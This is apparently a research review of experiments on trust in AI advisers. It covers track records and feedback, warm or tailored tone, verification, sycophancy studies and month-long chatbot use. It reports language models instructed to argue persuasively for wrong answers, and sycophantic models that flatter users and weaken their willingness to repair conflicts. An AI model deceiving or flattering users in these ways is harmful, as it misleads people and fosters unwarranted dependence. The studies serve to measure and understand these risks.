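Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their students may have differed. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, to an adviser with a perfect or a very poor record, and to a conversation or a hint. The hint was a single message stating which answer was correct, without giving reasons.

The test was also harder for the adviser because it now had to talk students out of the right answer they had been most sure of. Their average confidence was 95%, which lowered the chance baseline to about 3%.

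| Persuaded in the test | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The abstract gives the 48% and 38% without naming the experiment. The difference between them wasn't significant (p = .351), so it doesn't show that people prefer an adviser that is always wrong. With 97 students in these two groups, the true difference could range from about 30 points in favour of the always-wrong adviser to 10 points in favour of the other adviser.

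Comparing conversations with hints shows how much the adviser's arguments add to its bare recommendation. Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, and hints persuaded 17%. However, the instructions attributed the hint to "an experimental AI assistant" and called the conversation partner only "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made some students less willing to follow the hints.

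Jones and colleagues also asked whether conversation helps a reliable adviser build trust, beyond making each argument more persuasive. With feedback, a perfect record added 46 points to persuasion in conversations and 19 points for hints, which suggests that conversation does help. But their preregistered analysis used odds, the number of people persuaded for each person not persuaded. A perfect record multiplied the odds by about 8 in conversations and 5 for hints, and the difference wasn't significant. They conclude that students may simply have learned whether the adviser's recommendation was a reliable clue. Other conclusions are possible, because the record's effect on the odds could plausibly be anywhere from a third as large in conversations as for hints to eight times as large.

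### Whether trust is gained or only lost

Persuasion was already high in the first conversations, so Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with a lot of trust in language models and lose it when they learn of mistakes. Experiment 3 only partly supports this. In conversations, feedback lowered persuasion by the always-wrong adviser from 48% to 21%, but it raised persuasion by the always-right adviser from 38% to 67%. With about 50 students per group, a rise that large would rarely happen by chance.

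Trust in the adviser may not be the only reason for the rise. Feedback also showed students that two of the four answers they had felt sure about were wrong, which may have made them doubt themselves. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recommends varying feedback about the truth, the AI's accuracy and people's own judgment to find out which kind people learn from. A simple version would tell one group only how often the adviser had been right and another group only how often their own answers had been right.

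People who were persuaded in this test weren't necessarily careless. Someone whose adviser had been right four times, including twice on questions they had confidently got wrong, had good reason to follow it a fifth time. The experiment shows whether people respond to a track record, but not whether they respond by the right amount.

### Learning without being told the answer

An earlier experiment found that people can learn without feedback who gives good advice. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people to judge which of two boxes contained more dots. Each person did this 500 times, with advice from four virtual advisers, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Even people who were never told the correct answers were influenced more by the accurate advisers.

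They could have learned this from agreement. If a person is right with probability a and an independent adviser with probability b, the chance that they agree on a two-option question is

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers on 62% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%. Agreement is a more useful clue to an adviser's quality when people also consider how confident they are in their own answers. A person who is 95% sure of an answer can be fairly certain that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, but a person who is guessing learns very little from disagreement.

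Jones and colleagues' design ruled out this kind of learning. Every adviser agreed with the student on exactly two of the first four questions, and half the confident answers were wrong. So their result shows that students couldn't judge the adviser from its arguments alone, but it doesn't show that people never learn without feedback. The man on warfarin can test a chatbot on something he already knows, such as how leafy greens affect his medicine. If it gets that wrong, he has a reason to doubt what it says about ibuprofen.

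The students did resist some false arguments. Across the four experiments, when people were 90% sure of the first answer, language models were about 17 points more persuasive arguing for the truth than against it. When people were 50% sure, the difference was only about 1 point. Some students resisted an always-wrong adviser in the early conversations, where they got no feedback. Yet in the test, they were still as open to its advice as other students were to an adviser that had always been right. They seem to have rejected individual arguments without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

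Liu, Salvi and colleagues found signs that people sometimes rely less on a model after noticing it is wrong. When quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's argument for the wrong one, the share of its later recommendations they followed fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such fall with human persuaders. The analysis was exploratory, but the ten-question quiz gave people several chances to notice the model's errors.

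### Comparing chatbots with human advisers

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and was right in all or half of the first four conversations. Everyone received feedback. Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online this time and analysed the decisions of 263 people who received advice.

GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. These figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the person's existing answer. The test results, where the adviser always disagreed, look quite different:

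| Adviser | Right half the time before | Always right before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 90% |
| Human | 45% | 51% |

A perfect record helped GPT-5 significantly more than it helped the human advisers (p = .002). One possible reason is that human advisers often gave bad explanations for right answers. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Feedback would then confirm the answer, but the explanation would still suggest that the adviser knew little about the subject.

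The experiment therefore compares advisers that differed in more than whether they were human or AI. GPT-5 knew more, wrote messages about four times as long, and never gave up its assigned position, whereas human advisers gave up theirs in 6.4% of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues show how much such differences can matter. Their AI changed opinions by 4.1 points more than coached, elite competitive debaters, but the advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

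Human advisers also need to be motivated for the comparison with AI to be fair. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid human persuaders for each success, and Claude's lead was only about 8 points (67.5% to 59.9%). To test whether believing the adviser is an AI matters, researchers could show people identical replies and vary only the label. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants what the adviser was, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 thought it was an AI, as did 53% of those who talked to a human. People with human advisers were persuaded about equally often whether or not they suspected an AI.

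Sixty-six people were paired with GPT-5 because Jones and colleagues couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes. This weakens the random assignment, since people who take part at quiet times may differ from others. The researchers repeated the main comparisons without these people and got similar results.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

After the last conversation, participants rated the adviser. In Experiment 1, they rated how often it had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, with averages of 3.0 for the always-right adviser, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the always-wrong one. They also said they would be unlikely to follow the always-wrong adviser in real life (2.5 out of 7), although it had just persuaded 61% of them.

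The gap also appeared without feedback in Experiment 2. Students rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes (3.0, compared with 4.0 for each of the others), but all three advisers persuaded them equally often. This result didn't repeat in Experiment 3, where students who got no feedback didn't reliably rate the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people may notice evidence about an adviser without acting on it. People may also distrust an adviser but still find its argument convincing. The hints in Experiment 3 contained no argument, and after four mistakes with feedback they persuaded 6% of students, while conversations persuaded 21%. Asking people whether they trusted the adviser or had checked its reasoning would help separate these explanations.

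Trust ratings aren't always more sensitive than behaviour. In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment, people who received no feedback were influenced significantly more by accurate advisers (p = .01), but the difference in their trust ratings wasn't significant (p = .07).

An exit survey can't show when a belief changed. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes feedback that doesn't change people's stated beliefs, feedback that changes them too little, and feedback that changes them but not how much people rely on the AI. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure beliefs before and after the feedback.

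Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 decisions. The ratings predicted how often people switched to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. The correlations are this high partly because the researchers grouped decisions by trust rating and averaged each group, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Rating trust 30 times may have made people think about it more than they normally would.

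### Mistakes and intent to mislead

Jones and colleagues also asked participants at the end how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser received nearly identical ratings for error (5.7) and intent (5.9), although it had been following instructions to argue for wrong answers. Jones and colleagues warn that people may mistake a system working against them for one that is merely inaccurate.

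The two problems call for different responses. If a chatbot is bad at pharmacology, the man on warfarin can still trust its travel advice. But if someone has instructed it to promote a brand of painkiller, he should be suspicious of its advice about anything that company sells.

But five short conversations gave students little evidence about the adviser's motives, so it was reasonable for them to treat both explanations as about equally likely. The first question, whether the adviser "made errors or had incorrect information", is also ambiguous because an adviser that lies also says incorrect things. A choice between "it didn't know" and "someone told it to mislead me" would be clearer. Researchers would also need to include advisers that are wrong by accident, to see whether people can tell mistakes from lies.

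### How many participants are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual significance threshold, a comparison between two shares, p₁ and p₂, needs roughly this many people in each group:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A study needs 15 people per group to detect a difference as large as that between 67% and 21%, and 196 per group to detect one between 90% and 80%. Experiment 2 had 35 to 50 people per group, so it could rule out an effect as large as the one in Experiment 1 but not a difference of 10 points. Jones and colleagues based their sample size for Experiment 1 on the effect in a pilot study, which makes smaller effects easy to miss.

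Finer measures can help detect differences between advisers. Jones and colleagues recorded both whether people changed their answers and how far their confidence moved towards the adviser's answer. In Experiment 1, the always-right and mixed advisers differed significantly on the confidence measure (p = .026) but not on the number of changed answers (p = .086).

Collecting several answers from each person also increases power, but by less than it seems to, because a stubborn person tends to be stubborn every time. If n people each give m answers, and r is the correlation between answers from the same person, the data are worth about as much as this number of independent answers:

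effective answers = n × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If 100 people each give five answers, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 answers provide about as much information as 227 independent ones (500 ÷ 2.2, where 2.2 is 1 + 4 × 0.3). Analyzing them as 500 independent answers would make chance differences look significant too often.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, only one of each person's five conversations was a test, because the others built the track record. Pescetelli and Yeung collected far more data from each person by having everyone interact with all four advisers. However, this let people compare accurate and inaccurate advisers, which may make differences easier to notice than when someone uses a single chatbot.

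The number of questions matters too. Two questions, about the sourdough jar and about chess positions, made up a quarter of the tests in Experiment 3. The wrong answer to the sourdough question, day 5, was unusually hard to argue for. Across the experiments, GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend that answer. Jones and colleagues allowed for differences between questions in their analysis and dropped the sourdough question from Experiment 4, but a more even spread of questions would have made the results less dependent on a few puzzles.

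### Students and advisers with orders to persuade

The evidence that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one US university, whose average age was about 21. They received course credit rather than money for right answers, and conversations in Experiment 1 lasted only 1.2 minutes on average. People with more to lose might question an adviser longer or look for contradictions. The adults in Experiment 4 were older, but they all got feedback, so that experiment didn't test whether people outside the student group also fail to learn without it.

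The advisers also differed from ordinary chatbots. GPT-4.5 was instructed never to change its position, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually has no orders to win an argument and may admit a mistake when a user objects. Ordinary errors also tend to cluster in subjects where a model is weak, but these advisers were wrong about questions they could have answered correctly. It would be very unusual for an ordinary chatbot to get four out of four two-option questions wrong.

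These features make the experiments more relevant to a chatbot that a company has told to sell something than to one that makes honest mistakes. To study honest mistakes, researchers could use questions that a model gets wrong on its own, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, and let it answer without assigning it a position. They could then create each track record by choosing a series of right or wrong replies. The model could hedge or back down, and participants could learn from that as well as from feedback.

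## Separating a chatbot's manner from its content

In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversations persuaded students more often than one-line hints, but a conversation offers both reasons and a human-like manner. To measure the effect of the manner, researchers have to vary it while keeping the reasons the same. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang tried this in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) with a warm tone and explanations tailored to the user's background.

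### Four versions of the same argument

The 407 participants, all from the UK, read about a fictional city that plans to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they made the decision and rated their confidence in the experts again.

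Each participant talked to one of four versions of the assistant. The neutral version gave plain answers. The warm version praised the question ("Great question") and added emojis. The tailored version used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The last version was both warm and tailored.

| Version | Rated warmth | Rated use of background | Emotional trust | Competence trust | Fall in confidence in experts | Switched from approving to rejecting |
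|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.24 | 3.89 | 4.60 | 5.09 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Tailored | 4.73 | 5.52 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm | 5.37 | 3.86 | 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm and tailored | 5.46 | 5.74 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 8.2 | 56% |

The first two columns of ratings (out of 7) are manipulation checks, which test whether participants noticed what the researchers varied. These checks are necessary because building human-like features into a system is different from users seeing it as human-like, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Participants noticed both features, but tailoring also made the neutral assistant seem warmer, so the two weren't fully separate. Even the neutral assistant scored above the midpoint for warmth, so the study compares a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one.

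The neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each weakened this effect by almost 8 points, after controlling for differences between participants. The version with both didn't differ significantly from the neutral one (p = .285). Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, but they didn't test this.

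Neither feature significantly changed the budget decision. Of the people who first approved the budget, 57% later rejected it. But only about 70 people per version had first approved it, so the data are compatible with tailoring alone having any effect from a 22-point drop in the switch rate to a 10-point rise.

Yazan and colleagues also conclude that users are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert. The design can't show this, because the assistant always spoke last and ended its answers by encouraging participants to reconsider the budget. For a fair comparison, some participants would need to hear from the AI first and the experts last.

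Neither kind of trust differed significantly between versions of the assistant. The emotional-trust statements covered whether people felt secure, comfortable and content about relying on it. The "competence" statements covered whether it was unbiased and honest and had integrity, so they measured honesty. A participant who found the warm assistant honest but ignorant could not express this.

### Keeping the facts equal

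Making an answer friendlier can easily change its content. Suppose a neutral chatbot tells the man on warfarin not to take ibuprofen, and a warm one says it's "probably best to avoid it". The second reply is kinder, but it is also weaker advice. If he ignores it, a researcher can't tell whether the tone or the weaker wording was responsible. The risk is greater when comparing two differently trained models, because training language models to be warm can make them less accurate, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in a 2026 study cited by Yazan and colleagues.

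To keep the content the same, Yazan and colleagues wrote the arguments in advance and used them in every version of the chatbot. Each answer followed a template of one sentence, three bullet points and a closing line. Participants also received a list of questions to ask, which made the conversations more alike.

The versions still differed in other ways. Tailored answers averaged 119 words and the others 98, and both warmth and tailoring made the text easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant, though their interaction was. This result is inconclusive because the two features had themselves changed the length and readability. Making all the answers equally long before the experiment would be better. Also, only people in the tailored groups read beforehand that the assistant would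 use their background, and such a description can affect opinions by itself.

Researchers could check whether the arguments stayed the same across versions of a chatbot by asking raters who don't know which version produced each transcript to list every claim in it. They could then compare how many claims each version made, how accurate the claims were and how certain they sounded. Word counts can't show these differences. Other raters could judge the tone.

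A language model can help check whether a chatbot's manner and content vary as intended. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) instructed a chatbot to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against a proposal. GPT-5 then identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations and the intended opinion in all 50. This confirmed the intended differences but did not show that everything else was equal. The extroverted chatbot also scored as more agreeable and conscientious on a personality test.

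### Warmth when users can check the answers

The budget decision had no right answer, so it can't show whether warmth makes people accept mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify*, the same three researchers (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this by giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of its answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots before answering.

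Half the participants, chosen at random, had a warm chatbot. Its first answers were the neutral answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". Rewriting keeps the facts in the two versions more similar than generating each answer from scratch would.

Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's (p = .030). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, so someone who would accept 40% of the neutral chatbot's mistakes would accept about 57% of the warm one's. Warmth had almost the same estimated effect on agreement with right answers (odds 1.9 times as high, p = .057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters specifically when the chatbot is wrong, but one result falling just below the significance threshold and the other just above it doesn't show that the effects differ. If warmth had an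 effect, it probably made people agree more in general.

When participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth. Four saw it as a reason for doubt and three as a reason for trust. A researcher who relied on these explanations would have missed the effect.

### Conversational misinformation

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, studied a broader feature, how conversational a chatbot's replies are. Their 477 participants each sent one ready-made question to an AI health assistant, which replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The replies varied in how conversational they were, and participants got one of four levels of help with checking them: none, a warning icon, a verification button they could click, or one they had to click to continue.

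In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that people found the more conversational replies more credible. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

As with optional advice, people who chose to click may have differed from the others from the start. Comparing everyone who had the compulsory button with everyone who had no button avoids this problem.

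The assistant's replies were always false, so the study can't show whether a button helps people tell true claims from false ones or just makes them doubt both.

### What clicks, searches and time can measure

Clicks on a verification button are easy to count, but counting them misses people who check elsewhere. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues built a browser extension that recorded the address of every page participants visited during the task. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted non-AI web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. In their written explanations, only 33 said they always check.

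Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the accuracy of its answer significantly affected whether participants checked the answer elsewhere. Those who checked were therefore not focusing on the inaccurate answers.

Page visits are an imperfect measure too, because the extension didn't show whether anyone read or understood a page, and participants could delete addresses or use another browser. Most people also abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusual. Time is even harder to interpret, because three minutes on one answer could mean careful reading or an interruption. Researchers can ask about checking in a survey without tracking anyone, but the answers don't measure what people actually do. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, by Knor, Reiss and colleagues, for example, studied people's intentions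 to verify AI search results, which they may not carry out.

Checking doesn't guarantee a right answer. Yazan and colleagues found no detectable link between the number of non-AI pages people visited and their accuracy, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, so Yazan and colleagues suggest verifying answers with another AI. The evidence for this advice is weak, because the same people were no more accurate on the questions for which they used those tools more than usual. Something else about them may explain their better results.

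Pyae (2026) argues in *Verification Without Distrust* that people often check a chatbot's answers out of routine, not distrust. In a survey of 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots often, 67% said they double-check information before acting on it. Answers to this question had almost no correlation (.01) with how much people trusted chatbots. One respondent wrote that they usually trust the chatbot but "always check the response". The man on warfarin might look up every new painkiller because a bleed is dangerous, even if he thinks the chatbot is excellent.

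The survey doesn't show that trust and checking are unrelated, though. Pyae measured each with a single statement. When he excluded five people who gave the same response to every statement, the correlation became −.12, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −.28 to +.04.

The browser records are also evidence that trust and checking aren't completely separate. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit non-AI pages (p < .001). But they rated their trust after the task, so checking may have reduced their trust by revealing that half the answers were wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure trust beforehand and then vary only how serious the consequences of a mistake are. If people check more when the consequences are more serious but still expect the same share of right answers, the extra checking doesn't come from distrust.

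### What mediation analysis can't prove

Researchers often want to know whether a friendly manner increases reliance because it increases trust. Mediation analysis divides the effect into a part that passes through trust and a direct part:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of warmth on trust × link between trust and reliance)

Suppose a warm tone raises trust by 0.5 points out of 7 and makes people follow 6 percentage points more of a chatbot's advice. Suppose also that, among people who saw the same tone, those with one extra point of trust follow 8 percentage points more of the advice. The analysis attributes 0.5 × 8 = 4 percentage points to trust and the remaining 2 to the direct effect of tone.

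We could get these numbers even if trust had no effect on reliance. Suppose half the participants are easy-going and half are wary. With a neutral chatbot, easy-going people rate their trust at 6 and follow 70% of the advice, while wary people rate it at 4 and follow 54%. Temperament causes both differences. A warm tone adds 0.5 points to everyone's trust. It also makes everyone follow 6 percentage points more of the advice, because they don't like to contradict a friendly chatbot. The analysis still wrongly attributes 4 of the 6 points to trust, because it treats the difference between easy-going and wary people as an effect of trust.

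Researchers randomly assign the chatbot's tone but not participants' trust, so temperament or something else could affect both trust and reliance. Controlling for temperament helps only if researchers measure it well and account for all the other factors that could affect both. In the budget study, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants also rated their trust after the task, so relying on the assistant may have raised it.

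In that study, warmth lowered competence trust by 0.07 points. Each extra point of competence trust went with a further 3.5-point fall in confidence in the experts. The path through competence trust therefore accounts for about a quarter of a point (−0.07 × 3.5), compared with a direct effect of −7.2. Yazan and colleagues found no evidence that either kind of trust explained the effects of warmth or tailoring. People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI reported less competence trust, yet they were more likely to reject the budget after talking to the assistant.

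Mediation analyses of the same experiment can also suggest different explanations. In a conference abstract, Liao and Sundar reported that conversational replies increased trust by creating social presence, the feeling of being with another person. In the journal abstract, the explanation is that such replies make people less likely to think of machines as mechanical and unable to detect emotions. Both could be true, but someone who feels they are talking to a person will probably also see the chatbot as less mechanical, so it is hard to tell which perception, if either, caused the trust.

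Researchers could better test why warmth might increase reliance by varying the chatbot's warmth and also showing a random half of participants how it did on 50 earlier questions. This record is good evidence of the chatbot's accuracy, so its tone should hardly affect how competent those participants think it is. If warmth increases reliance only among people who haven't seen the record, it probably works by making the chatbot seem competent. If it increases reliance equally in both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as reluctance to contradict a friendly adviser. The record might make people read each reply less closely, so researchers would need to check that both groups noticed the tone.

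### Flattery and agreement

The warm chatbots in both of Yazan and colleagues' experiments praised users' questions, so flattery could explain some of the effects of warmth. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as excessively agreeing with, flattering or validating users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

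A 2025 version of the paper includes an experiment that varied sycophancy and human-like style separately. The estimates imply these effects of sycophancy on trust:

| Effect of sycophancy on | Less human-like style | More human-like style |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.44 | +0.09 |
| Moral trust | +0.55 | +0.01 |

Sycophancy increased both kinds of trust when the style was less human-like, but had almost no effect when it was more human-like. This difference in effect was significant only for moral trust. An experiment that varied sycophancy with just one style could have found a clear effect or none, depending on the style.

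Eder and colleagues studied agreement without deliberate flattery. Their 1,000 participants discussed topics such as space exploration with a chatbot that took a randomly chosen side. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion, even though the model was the same. This is a problem for studies of perceived competence, because agreement alone can raise a chatbot's rating.

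Participants changed their opinions more when the chatbot disagreed with them, even though they rated it less persuasive. But like Liu and colleagues' debates, the study had no control group to show how much opinions would have changed anyway.

Instructing a chatbot to agree with everyone on factual questions would also change how often it is right. To avoid this, researchers can do as Jones and colleagues did and choose questions that people answer correctly half the time, so that a chatbot that is always right agrees with them on half the questions and corrects them on the rest. If people think the chatbot is less competent after a correction, even when they have seen proof that it was right, they are penalising disagreement rather than inaccuracy.

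## Measuring reliance over weeks when no answer is right or wrong

Choosing questions that people answer correctly half the time works only if the questions have correct answers. Suppose the man on warfarin has fallen out with his sister. He asks the chatbot whether to apologise, has it draft the message, and talks to it most evenings because the house is quiet. Nobody can mark these replies right or wrong, so researchers can't calculate relative AI reliance or calibration for them.

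People often use conversational AI in ways where no answer is right or wrong. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these users had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

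The judge-advisor design doesn't suit such uses either. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that long conversations rarely have a single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. A chatbot may influence how a user sees a problem long before it recommends anything, and a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation.

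### How much of a draft survives

For writing tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues propose counting how many of the chatbot's words or suggestions people adopt, or measuring the edit distance between drafts. Edit distance is the smallest number of words you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

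Suppose the chatbot drafts "I am sorry I missed your birthday dinner". The man could send any of these messages:

| Message sent | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I am sorry I forgot your birthday dinner | 1 word replaced | 1 ÷ 8 = 0.13 |
| I am not sorry I missed your birthday dinner | 1 word inserted | 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11 |
| Forgive me for not coming on Saturday | 7 words replaced, 1 deleted | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |

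The second message is the closest to the draft but means the opposite. The third contains the chatbot's whole idea and gets the highest possible score. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest measuring how similar two texts are in meaning (semantic similarity). That would help with the third message, though such measures can still miss a "not".

Neither measure shows what the man would have written alone. Most apologies for a missed birthday contain "sorry" and "birthday", so his message would overlap somewhat with the AI's draft anyway, just as agreement rates include answers that would have matched without the advice. Researchers could ask him to write his own draft first and measure how much the final message differs from it. Even then, copying the AI's draft word for word wouldn't prove he was careless, because he may have read it carefully and liked it.

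Planting errors is a more direct way to test how carefully someone checks what the chatbot writes. Researchers could have the chatbot call the dinner a lunch and see whether he corrects it. This gives an open-ended task one detail with a right answer. But someone who catches every planted error may still accept bad advice about whether to apologise.

### Judging reliance by its results

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose looking at outcomes, such as whether users reached their goal and how they felt days or weeks later. They suggest these definitions:

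- **Appropriate reliance:** the user relies on the model and gets the desired outcome.
- **Over-reliance:** the user relies on the model and doesn't get it.
- **Under-reliance:** the user doesn't rely on the model and doesn't get the outcome, when only relying on it would have worked.

The definition of under-reliance includes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but the definition of over-reliance doesn't. If the man sends the chatbot's apology and his sister ignores it, he counts as having over-relied, even if no message could have won her over. If she forgives him, his reliance counts as appropriate, even if the message was bad and she was about to forgive him anyway.

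Researchers can't find out how one person would have fared with a different chatbot or with none, but they can estimate the average effect across groups. They can randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and compare how lonely each group is at the end of a month. They don't need to judge which replies were good to make this comparison.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with OpenAI for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed data from the 981 who completed the study.

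The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). People in the personal and non-personal groups got a daily prompt to discuss, while those in the open-ended group could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline included any dependence that developed in the first few days.

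The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people were less lonely on average after the study, especially those who had used the engaging voice. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reported no significant effects of mode or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. Both versions cover 981 people, so the change probably came from the analysis rather than new data. A trial with nine combinations and four outcomes can be analysed in many ways, so preregistering the main comparison would make the result easier to trust.

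The revised result also provides little evidence about whether using ChatGPT affects loneliness, because all participants used it and the result compares only different ways of using it.

### Heavy users and lonely users

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to report more dependence and problematic use.

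As in the Edinburgh survey, these links could run either way, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The researchers controlled for people's loneliness at the start, but that can't account for events during the study. Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and 20 of 100 participants go through a break-up in the second week. They become lonelier and start using the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of five. At the end of the month, the heavy users will be lonelier than others who started with the same score.

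*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier study that lasted a week, found a link in the opposite direction. People who sent a companion chatbot more messages had a larger drop in loneliness (p = .046), though this analysis was exploratory. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies differed in their companions, samples and length. In both studies, people chose how much to write, so neither result shows what would happen if someone used a chatbot more.

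To find out, researchers could ask a random half of participants to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for 20, then compare everyone in the two groups, regardless of how long they actually used it. Actual use would also have to differ enough between the groups to matter. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum.

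### Why people choose a chatbot to confide in

In three studies, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI.

Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgmental than the human (by 1.93 points) and better at giving advice (by 0.63), but very slightly less emotionally supportive (by 0.10). For many of them, the main attraction was apparently not being judged, which matches the embarrassment that one of Brandtzaeg and Følstad's respondents mentioned. This motive has little to do with competence, since making a chatbot more accurate generally wouldn't make it less judgmental.

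In two of the studies, the researchers then ignored people's choices and randomly assigned them a five-minute chat with an AI (GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6) or a human. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who talked to it rated the conversation more highly than those who talked to a human did. On most measures, this was not true among people who had chosen a human. A language model rated the AI as equally empathetic in both groups' transcripts, so the difference probably lay in how people experienced the replies. A study that lets everyone talk to the partner they prefer will therefore overestimate how much other people would like an AI confidant.

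Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human. But participants answered immediately after the chat, and the human alternative was a stranger, so those who chose an AI might still prefer to talk to someone close to them.

The same researchers also analysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial and found that people's preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations had turned personal. Users partly determine how personal a conversation becomes, even when researchers assign the topic.

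### Liking a chatbot and wanting it back

People may go back to a chatbot because they enjoy it, or because they miss it when they stop using it. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people sometimes want things they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with chatbots that try to build a relationship with the user.

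They varied this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a trait:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers used five values of λ, from −1 to 1. The model was cold and formal at −1 and behaved as usual at 0. At 1, it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. Unlike a model only prompted to be warm, a steered model hardly changed its manner when simulated users asked it to.

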